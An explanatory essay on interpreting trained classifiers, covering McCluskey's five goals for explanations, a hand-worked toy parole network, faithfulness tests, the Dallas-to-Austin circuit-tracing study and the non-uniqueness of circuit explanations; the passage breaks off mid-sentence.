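# Explaining what a trained classifier has learned: which goals can be met, and which take human-level understanding

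## What a classifier learns, and five things people want from an explanation of it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a category. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort X-ray images by whether they show a fracture, or rate prisoners as likely or unlikely to reoffend. A programmer can write the sorting rule by hand, but in machine learning an algorithm derives it from examples. The resulting program may sort very well even though nobody, including its makers, can state the rule in ordinary terms. Attempts to state it are called interpretability or explainable AI.

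Users have wanted such statements for a long time. In *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, a lecture on industrial uses of machine learning, Kodratoff (1994) reported that the applications had almost nothing in common except that their users all demanded results they could comprehend. But researchers, he added, did not understand comprehensibility. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) still found no agreed definition of interpretability and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Whether anyone can explain a trained classifier therefore depends on what the person asking would accept as an explanation.

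### How training produces a rule

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the standard description of the task. The learning algorithm receives training examples, each of which pairs a list of feature values with a correct answer, and builds a function that maps feature values to answers. The function is judged by how well it does on examples that were not used to build it. When the answers come from a fixed list of classes, the task is called classification.

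A neural network is one kind of function that such an algorithm can build. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer holds while the network processes a particular input. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

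Training usually starts from random parameters. The algorithm runs an example through the network, compares the output with the recorded answer, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples, and nobody picks the final values by hand.

### A parole score worked by hand

Courts already use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release or detain, as Lipton notes. Here is an invented network for that purpose, far smaller than any in use. It has three inputs: *c*, the number of past convictions; *g*, the prisoner's age in decades; and *j*, which is 1 if the prisoner has a job waiting on release and 0 if not. Two units feed a final score, and a score above zero means "refuse parole".

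*h₁* = max(0, 0.8*c* − 0.5*g* + 0.1)

*h₂* = max(0, 0.3*g* + 0.9*j* − 0.4)

score = 0.7*h₁* − 0.6*h₂* + 0.05

The nine numbers in these formulas are the parameters. For a man of 24 with three convictions and a job offer, *h₁* is 1.3 and *h₂* is 1.22, and that pair is the activation. The score is 0.91 − 0.732 + 0.05 = 0.228, so the output is "refuse".

Why? Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a complete answer:

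score = 0.56*c* − 0.53*g* − 0.54*j* + 0.36

His convictions add 1.68, his age takes off 1.272, the job offer takes off 0.54, and the constant adds 0.36. Nothing else affected his score. This sum applies whenever both units are above zero; otherwise a different sum applies. For a man of 50 with three or fewer convictions, *h₁* is zero, so his score is −0.18*g* − 0.54*j* + 0.29 and doesn't depend on how many convictions he has. Every decision by a network of this kind, whatever its size, can be written as an exact weighted sum. Networks built from more complicated functions don't simplify in this way, but their formulas are just as exact.

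Training produces the untidy decimals. Suppose the records show that the man of 24 went free and did not reoffend, so his score should have been lower. The weight of 0.7 affects the score in proportion to *h₁*, which is 1.3. With a step size of 0.01, the algorithm therefore lowers that weight by 0.01 × 1.3 = 0.013, to 0.687. After many thousands of these changes, the weight has no particular meaning by itself.

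A prisoner could make some use of the sum if it had only four terms, but if it had a thousand, he would have a true reason that he could do little with. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, draw this distinction between a true reason and an explanation with the question "Why is that car red?" It may be true that the car reflects light of certain wavelengths, that its owner likes red, and that the dealer had no other colour. Which of these explains anything depends on who is asking and for what purpose. On their account, a reason is an explanation only if it is relevant to that purpose and lets the hearer act in a more informed way.

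### Three meanings of "the concept it learned"

People who ask what concept a classifier has learned may mean the set of inputs it accepts. For the parole network, this is every possible prisoner whose score is above zero. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) addresses this question using only the network's outputs. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained network and uses the answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that approximates how the network sorts inputs. The measure of success is fidelity, meaning how closely the tree agrees with the network. Even a tree with perfect fidelity could reach its answers by steps that have no counterpart inside the network.

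Other people use "what a classifier learns" to mean its internal computation. Two networks can accept exactly the same inputs but compute their scores differently. For example, if we double the three numbers inside *h₁* and halve its weight in the score, the activation for the man of 24 contains 2.6 instead of 1.3, but everyone's score stays the same. This difference is trivial, but larger networks can differ in nontrivial ways.

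A third group means the human concept that the classifier approximates, such as *chair* or *likely to reoffend*. A classifier can fit every available case perfectly and still not match that concept. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, gives an AI system several small worlds of objects, with some objects marked in each, and asks for a single formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. A solver checks the formula exactly. Some systems passed with bulky formulas that split the problem into cases, especially where the worlds allowed accidental shortcuts. Those formulas did not capture the general condition that determined which objects were marked.

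The learned concept is whatever in the trained model determines which inputs it classifies as X. The intended concept is what people mean by X when they build the classifier, label its data or use it. An explanation of the learned concept can describe which inputs fall under it or how it works inside the model, but neither description alone is enough to tell how close the learned concept is to the intended one.

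### McCluskey's argument and his five goals

In 2017 the blogger Peter McCluskey published an essay against calling neural networks black boxes. He argued that an explanation of a network's decision always exists in the form of a weighted sum, so he thought it plainly wrong to worry that a future prisoner who asks why he was denied parole might hear that nobody can find out, even in principle. His example of such a sum had coefficients such as 0.79316 and 0.020733 and was to continue for another 20 or 1,000 terms. He argued that networks are hard to understand mostly because the information they encode is complex, and otherwise because their designers were pursuing goals unrelated to being understood. He compared them to the tax code, which is hard to grasp although every line of it is public.

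Opacity may have causes other than complexity. Besold and Uckelman cite three from Burrell's work: deliberate secrecy, the public's inability to read code, and a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. McCluskey's argument addresses the mismatch, but it would not help a prisoner whose parole formula is a trade secret. Loizos Michael, of the Open University of Cyprus, thinks models seem opaque because the intermediate concepts they form need not match familiar human ones.

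The toy network gives Michael's view some support. The unit *h₁* is about as simple as a unit can be, yet it computes something for which English has no word; "a long record for one's age" comes close. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave people short logic programs to study and measured comprehension by how accurately they could then classify new material without looking at the program again. The program's complexity affected comprehension, but so did the presence of helper concepts with no meaningful name, only a symbol such as "p1". This is evidence that complexity isn't the only factor, but the programs were tiny beside a neural network, so McCluskey could still say that complexity dominates at scale.

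McCluskey's second point was about the audience. People turn down the explanations that exist, he wrote, because they want an explanation to do several things, and they have chosen those things with too little regard for whether they are feasible. He suspected that the wants are usually some combination of five, where X might be the concept of a chair or the decision to parole someone:

1. Translate X into the language of philosophers or of ordinary conversation, without losing any information.
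2. Express X without numbers that look arbitrary.
3. Express X in a form that fits within human working memory.
4. Separate out the understanding of X that matters in one context, and hide the complexity that is there to handle more obscure contexts.
5. Understand X in a way that fully reflects the human intentions that influence what counts as an X.

He claimed that some of these are at least as hard as creating human-level AI, and possibly harder, but he did not say which ones or offer any proof. Only the understanding of intentions seemed to him both missing from the models of the time and possibly important for human-level AI.

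He also suggested why people expect something nicer than the long sum. When a person considers a single case, such as whether this object is a chair, context lets them dismiss most considerations as irrelevant, and they use a rich model of what other people intend to choose which to keep. The resulting short explanation feels like the whole rule, but it depends on a great deal that the speaker didn't have to say.

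In the essay, McCluskey called himself quite uncertain about how much harm the confusion does. His belief that neural networks reflect how humans implement concepts came largely from playing with them in the early 1990s. One reader replied that this resemblance is too unclear to rely on, and that people would put much less trust in a thinker that was as clear as they are overall but clear and confused in different places. The list of goals does not depend on that dispute. McCluskey listed what people want from the explanation itself, whereas Lipton's survey sorted the purposes for which people want interpretability, such as trust and fair decisions, and then the properties of models and techniques that might provide it.

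### One explanation, some goals met and others missed

Anyone can put the parole network's three formulas into a sort of English by reading them aloud, as "multiply the convictions by 0.8, subtract half the age in decades, add 0.1," and so on. This version is lossless in the sense that a listener could work out every decision from it by hand. But it keeps all the arbitrary-looking numbers, and nobody could keep it in mind if it had a thousand terms.

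With simpler numbers, the rule is to refuse parole when the number of convictions plus one exceeds the age in decades, counting a job offer as an extra decade. This is easy to remember, and it gives the right answer for the man of 24, since 4 is more than 3.4. But it disagrees with the network about a man of 29 with two convictions and no job offer. Under the simpler rule he is refused parole, because 3 is more than 2.9, while the network's output for him is −0.057, so he is granted it.

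We could instead tell the man of 24 that he would have gone free with two convictions rather than three. This explanation is true (his score would have been −0.332), short, and leaves out everything that made no difference to him. But it doesn't help predict the outcome for the man of 50, whose second and third convictions make no difference.

An explanation could be complete, tidy and brief and still not account for intentions. The classifier's sum contains the weight on past convictions, but it doesn't show whether those convictions stand for what the parole board cares about or for how heavily the police patrolled a neighbourhood. McCluskey's own example was a network that rates orange-haired people as more likely to reoffend than bald people.

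The same separation appears in commercial work. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), on rules for choosing which customers to target, calls a rule comprehensible if it is transparent, complete and conversational. Its example is a sentence that picks out a customer who lives in Chicago and has not bought anything for thirty days. On this view, long rule lists and large decision trees may be transparent and complete, but nobody could say them in conversation. Lipton goes further, arguing that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

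### An older bundle: Michalski's postulate

People were combining these demands long before deep learning. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) stated his comprehensibility postulate, which Craven quotes in full. It requires the results of machine induction to be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. The components of these descriptions should be comprehensible as single "chunks" of information (units that a person holds in working memory as one item), be directly interpretable in natural language, and relate quantitative and qualitative concepts in an integrated way.

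Michalski's postulate includes much of McCluskey's list in weaker form. Michalski asked for natural language but didn't require a translation that loses nothing. He limited each component to a single chunk but didn't limit the number of components. He accepted numbers if they connect with qualitative concepts. His requirement that descriptions resemble an expert's comes close to requiring that they reflect human intentions, though an expert may describe a category well without knowing why people drew its boundary where they did. He didn't ask for explanations to leave out what is irrelevant to the case at hand. Craven allows for this when he observes that in some domains people need explanations of individual classifications but don't need a complete description of the model.

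Michalski's theory used simplicity for a separate purpose, to choose among hypotheses. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) recounts that any set of examples fits an unlimited number of hypotheses, so a learning algorithm needs some criterion for preferring one, and the usual criterion is simplicity. A simple description in plain words isn't always one that people find natural. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (an older paper, put online in 2013) tested categories from Michalski's own clustering algorithm, which had divided pictures of toy-like trains into two groups. Trains in one group had a short car and a closed top, and trains in the other had either two cars or a car with a jagged top. None of the 13 people tested sorted the pictures into those groups.

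Thirteen is a small sample, and people may understand the description of a category even if they did not arrive at it themselves. In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found people who could not work out a relational concept from examples but applied it correctly once they had a learning system's definition. So the train descriptions may have been perfectly usable, but those 13 people would not have come up with them, and Michalski's postulate required descriptions to meet both conditions.

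## How explanations are tested

Michalski's train descriptions were true of the pictures but did not come naturally to people. The opposite fault, where people readily accept an explanation that is untrue of the classifier, is harder to notice. Researchers call an explanation plausible if its audience finds it convincing, and faithful if it is true of what the model computes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) define an explanation of an internal state as faithful if it correctly describes the state's causal role in producing the output.

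### Who takes part, and in what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that most evaluations relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do.

In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the explanation try it in the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with its help while researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include explanations written by people as a standard of comparison.

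Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper because it uses a simplified task, often with lay people. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, and shows that a method does well on it. This is informative only if experiments with people have already linked the measure to comprehension. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the choice of measures among the field's open problems.

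Lipton distinguished three ways in which a model might be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and we have it if, for instance, we can prove that training will converge to a single solution.

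The parole network is simulatable, since a person can work through it with a pencil. It is hardly decomposable, because *h₁* has no everyday meaning, and training from another random start is not guaranteed to reach the same nine numbers. Even parts that look readable can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include indicators of old age or weak immunity. He adds that people have none of these forms of transparency, but their accounts of their own decisions can still be useful.

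### What it shows to pass each test

In a simulation test, a person or another model receives the explanation and predicts what the classifier will do with new inputs. Muggleton and colleagues tested people this way in their experiments with logic programs. The simplified parole rule would predict the network's output correctly for the man of 24 and incorrectly for the man of 29, and its overall score would be its fidelity to the network. A high score shows that the explanation contains enough information to predict the output for inputs like those in the test. As with TREPAN's decision trees, a high score doesn't show that the network follows the same steps.

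Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums. The theory that he could do arithmetic predicted his taps very well. But when the psychologist Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Šekrst and Geld compare him with an image classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

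A language model can also do the simulating. OpenAI researchers gave one a proposed label for a neuron in GPT-2, an early language model, and had it use only that label to predict where in a text the neuron would be active. According to Šekrst and Geld, the researchers warned that a label may score well by describing something merely correlated with what the neuron does.

In a reconstruction test, a second system tries to rebuild the thing explained from its explanation. Engineers train and score natural language autoencoders (NLAs) this way. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into an activation. A perfect score shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. For example, anyone who has the parole network can rebuild the activation 1.3 and 1.22 from the words "a man of 24 with three convictions and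 a job offer", but those words don't explain how the network uses either number.

Šekrst and Geld give an example closer to real NLA output. Its first clause links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and its second adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first clause is enough to locate the state, we could replace the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording happened to shift the rebuilt activation.

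In an intervention test, the researcher changes the part that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the explanation is that *h₁* registers a long record for one's age and counts towards refusal. Setting *h₁* to zero should then help the man of 24, and his score does fall, from 0.228 to −0.682. The same result refutes the claim that *h₁* stands for good job prospects. Passing the test shows that the part has the predicted effect in the cases tried, but several labels may predict the same effect.

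The result can also depend on how the researcher makes the change. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments vary. It also re-examines three published circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that supposedly produce some behaviour. Two of them were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely.

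An explanation's usefulness in a real task is separate from its accuracy. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Even a crude explanation would be useful if it let a doctor notice this before the hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care. But a false explanation can also be useful, at least to the institution that gives it. For example, a prisoner might be satisfied with a reason that had nothing to do with how the model scored him. Lipton observes that European rules on a right to explanation left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

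### The Dallas experiment

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest intervention tests on a commercial system, done by researchers at the AI company Anthropic on its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

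The neurons of such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The team therefore trained a substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The team then computed an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features contributed to one another and to the answer. They grouped related features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, along with some shortcut reasoning.

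The path was still a hypothesis about the model. The team settled on its labels and groups before testing it, then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly changed the Texas features.

The researchers then ran a matching prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the group of Texas features and activated the California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced.

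However, the features belong to the substitute model, not the original. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method and measure how far the two models diverge. For a small 18-layer model, their best substitute chose the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or predicted with very high confidence. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they note that the mechanisms may still differ. They also made matching changes in both models and found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

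*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way the substitute can go wrong. In a toy model whose workings were known, the transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this. This fault would tend to hide a step like Texas rather than invent one, so it seems more worrying for graphs that show no intermediate step.

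Šekrst and Geld, who otherwise criticize surrogates, accept that the Dallas check is somewhat independent, because "Sacramento" came from the original model. That seems right, but it is less clear how often such a check would succeed. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

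The Dallas study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for a valid explanation of this kind:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, and not, for example, the procedure that picks words from the network's output.
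- Ontic: it refers to real entities within the model.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a step-by-step chain of causes leading to the behaviour, where a correlation or a general law would not be enough.
- Falsifiable: it yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The simplified parole rule is falsifiable but doesn't give a chain of causes inside the network. The Dallas graph does give one, but it is ontic only to the extent that the transcoder's features correspond to something in Claude. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate states to closely match the model's activations at each layer.

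Two explanations can both look valid and still conflict. For example, two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

| Virtue | Meaning |
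|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the observations already collected |
| Precision | How tightly it limits what anyone should expect to observe, if it is true |
| Prior | How probable it was on background knowledge alone |
| Descriptiveness | The part of accuracy that comes from explaining each observation separately |
| Co-explanation | The part of accuracy that comes from explaining observations together |
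| Power | The part of precision that concerns possible observations taken singly |
| Unification | The part of precision that comes from connecting possible observations |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities (parsimony), few bits (conciseness), or a short program that generates the explanation (complexity) |
| Fruitfulness | Success with observations made after the explanation was formed, including use in new tasks |
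| Falsifiability | Clear predictions that could fail |
| Hard-to-varyness | No small edit improves the balance of accuracy against complexity |
| Nomologicity | Appeal to general laws about neural networks |

Co-explanation is the logarithm of the probability of all the observations together, minus the sum of the logarithms of their separate probabilities. Suppose we know only that the parole network must treat two prisoners with identical records alike. Each prisoner has a 1/2 probability of being refused. The probability that both are refused is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the decisions were independent. If the network refuses both, our explanation has one bit of co-explanation.

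An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity. For example, we could patch the simplified parole rule with an exception for 29-year-old men with two convictions and no job offer. If patches like this, which add little complexity, keep increasing that difference, the rule wasn't hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider hard-to-varyness, simplicity and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

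### Whether there is one right explanation to find

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether strict tests rule out all but one explanation, using networks so small that they could list every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These always produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

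Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside a chosen subset of the network and running what was left, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for every way to read its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

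They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each placement of those values with an intervention like the Texas swap, changing a value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

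Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, but in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Selecting for the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

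An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who wants only prediction and control could be content with any explanation that provides them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues think that researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it serves their purpose. This is a good answer to someone troubled by explanations at different levels, but a weaker answer to the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed. Their explanations gave incompatible accounts of which gate a unit computes, rather than describing the network at different levels.

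Another response is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest making fuller use of causal abstraction, a framework for matching an algorithm's variables to a network's states. Researchers would then also have to justify whatever they leave out. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated.

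Most interpretability papers have used only linear matchings, in which a variable corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. They do so on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. The restriction to linear matchings is reasonable on that evidence, but it is still an assumption.

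Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They require an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer. This requirement would presumably rule out many of the 85 circuits, because deleting units changes the activations in later layers. It would be less useful for choosing between two interpretations of the same activations.

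The XOR networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some must produce nearly the same result, and the small difference doesn't change a decision that has enough margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports exhaustive tests on groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

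Researchers have not settled whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the differences between those circuits were superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison on another set of circuits, which were not interchangeable.

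Researchers can still make more modest claims with confidence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one working example proves that some circuit of at most a given size is sufficient, whereas proving that no smaller circuit would do requires ruling out every smaller one. Similarly, the Sacramento result supports the claim that Claude used an intermediate state for Texas, and that claim could be true under many accounts of the rest of the computation. These tests can often show whether a given factor made a difference, but they may be unable to identify one true account of the whole classifier.

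### A false label that is right nine times in ten

Ameisen and colleagues at first misinterpreted a feature while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They had labelled features by reading passages in which each was active. This one seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5", because such a sum followed in the passages, but it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

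Addition is simple enough to check every case. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and 1,000 of them end in 5. Suppose the feature is labeled "active when the sum ends in 5", but is actually active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order, which happens in 200 sums. The label is right about those 200 sums and the 9,000 that don't end in 5, and wrong about the other 800, such as 27 + 38. Its accuracy is 92% across all the sums, but would be 100% if it were tested only where the feature is active.

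A carelessly chosen intervention would not have exposed the error. Under either label, suppressing the feature while the model adds 36 and 59 should make the answer less likely to end in 5. The sum 27 + 38 distinguishes the labels, because under the false one the feature should be active there and suppressing it should affect the answer. In fact, the model has other features for 7 + 8, which also feed into the features that make the answer end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much worse among the features involved in refusing requests, where nobody can list every case to check.

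## Translation into ordinary language without loss: what it would take

The feature that Ameisen and colleagues first labelled "the sum ends in 5" has a correct label that is almost as short, "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". If we treat the feature as simply on or off, anyone who reads the correct label can work out the feature's state for all 10,000 sums, so the label describes it in ordinary words without loss. In *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017), McCluskey suspected that people want a label like this for every decision and every concept, however complex.

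A translation might describe only which inputs a classifier accepts, or also the steps of its internal computation. Anyone who can recover the steps can also work out which inputs the classifier accepts, so an obstacle to describing the accepted inputs is also an obstacle to translating the computation. Most of the arguments below concern the accepted inputs.

Reading the parole network's formulas aloud trivially meets this goal and takes about a minute. Doing the same for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google language model with roughly four billion parameters, would take about 127 years at one number per second.

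A lossless translation into ordinary language would not help anyone understand the model better. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers can already access every calculation a network makes but don't regard this as understanding the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental forces and can see and move every particle, but still can't explain how the whole system behaves.

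The goal therefore has to restrict the vocabulary to words people already use, in their usual senses. In conversation, people say "three convictions" or "nearly half", but they don't multiply one sum by 0.020733 and add it to another. Even with this restriction, a list of every possible prisoner, with "refuse" or "release" beside each, would qualify, because it would be in plain English and would lose nothing. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that we can define a concept by pointing to every instance, such as every metro system on earth for "metro", or by stating the conditions a thing must meet.

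So the goal also needs a limit on length. The text can be long, since fitting an explanation into working memory is a separate goal, but somebody has to be able to read all of it. We can now define a lossless translation as a text that is short enough to read in full, is written in words its audience already uses, and lets that audience work out the classifier's answer to every possible input.

### How many classifiers there are to describe

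Suppose a classifier uses only two yes-or-no facts about a prisoner: whether he has a previous conviction and whether he has a job waiting. These facts divide prisoners into four kinds. The classifier may accept or reject each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classifiers. Identifying one of the 16 takes four bits, one for each kind of prisoner.

With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers. Singling out an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. Suppose we describe it in English with a vocabulary of 4,096 words. Since 4,096 is 2¹², each word can supply at most 12 bits.

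| Yes-or-no features | Bits needed for an arbitrary classifier | Fewest words that could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 86 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87,382 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 89,478,486 |

At best, a paragraph could describe an arbitrary classifier with 10 features, but one with 20 would take a book. Real descriptions would be several times longer, because the table counts every string of words as a meaningful description, and most are nonsense. Twenty features is also very few, since even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 100.

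A cleverer notation would not help much. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ bit strings shorter than 1,014 bits, so in any notation, fewer than one in a thousand of the classifiers with ten features can be described in fewer than 1,014 bits instead of the full 1,024. This applies to mathematics and invented languages as much as to English.

### Why trained classifiers are easier to describe, and what remains

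The classifiers people train aren't arbitrary, and they can have much shorter descriptions. Consider one that adds up 20 weighted yes-or-no answers and a constant, then accepts the input if the total is above zero. If we store each of its 21 numbers in 16 bits, the complete description takes 336 bits, far fewer than the million or so that an arbitrary classifier of 20 such answers can require. A network's parameters, together with the rules for combining them, already describe it, so we can't use the counting argument to show that it needs a longer description.

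Success on new cases is further evidence of a pattern. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs with 20 binary features, then gets 95% of the others right. If the correct answers were arbitrary, the network could learn nothing about the others from the training examples and would get about half of them right. So the answers must follow some regularity, and the network must have captured most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point in terms of compression. On their account, data have structure if we can describe the process that generates them in fewer bits than the data themselves, and a model generalises to the extent that it has learned such structure.

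Training alone doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a pattern someone could describe. Freiesleben notes that networks can fit random noise perfectly, and a network that has memorised noise has no such pattern. But most classifiers that people want explained work on new cases, and for them the reply is sound.

It does not show that the description can be short in ordinary words. The description takes only 336 bits as a list of weights, but the regularity may have no short expression in terms such as "job", "conviction" and "old for a first offender". We can always turn the list into English by explaining how to run the network and then reading out the numbers, but this is the trivial translation again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the file it compresses.

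The translation must also describe the network's mistakes. The network that is right about 95% of new inputs is wrong about more than 50,000 of them. Even a perfect description of the true regularity would be wrong about what the network does on all of those inputs. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the translator could describe it in a sentence or two, but otherwise the translation must list them.

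Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true. That is a reason to hope it is true, but little evidence that it is. Even if it is true, people might first have to learn concepts they have no words for. The counting argument therefore doesn't settle whether a trained classifier can be translated into ordinary language without loss. That depends on how closely the regularities it has learned match those people already have words for.

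### Whether anyone can define a chair

Everyday words are hard to translate into other everyday words. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is playing a game that nobody wins. Some take skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family, who may share a build, a walk or an eye colour without all having any one feature in common.

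In 1975 the psychologists Rosch and Mervis tested this idea on six categories, including fruit, vehicles and furniture. They had people list the attributes of 20 items in each category. The furniture ranged from a chair to a telephone. Few attributes, if any, applied to all 20 items in a category. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category were also the ones people rated as its best examples.

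A chair is a good example of furniture, but "chair" is hard to define without loss too, because the definition can't allow even one exception. We might begin with "a seat for one person, with legs and a back". This excludes beanbag chairs, which have no legs. If we drop the legs, we let in car seats, which few people would call chairs. Requiring a chair to stand on its own excludes car seats, but it also excludes hanging chairs. A chair in a doll's house isn't a seat for any person. Some of the difficulty comes from what the maker meant the object to be, which is the subject of McCluskey's fifth goal. "Chair" is still probably easier to define than "game", since Rosch's later work found that people list many more common attributes for chairs than for furniture in general.

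The argument from such failures to trained classifiers has three premises:

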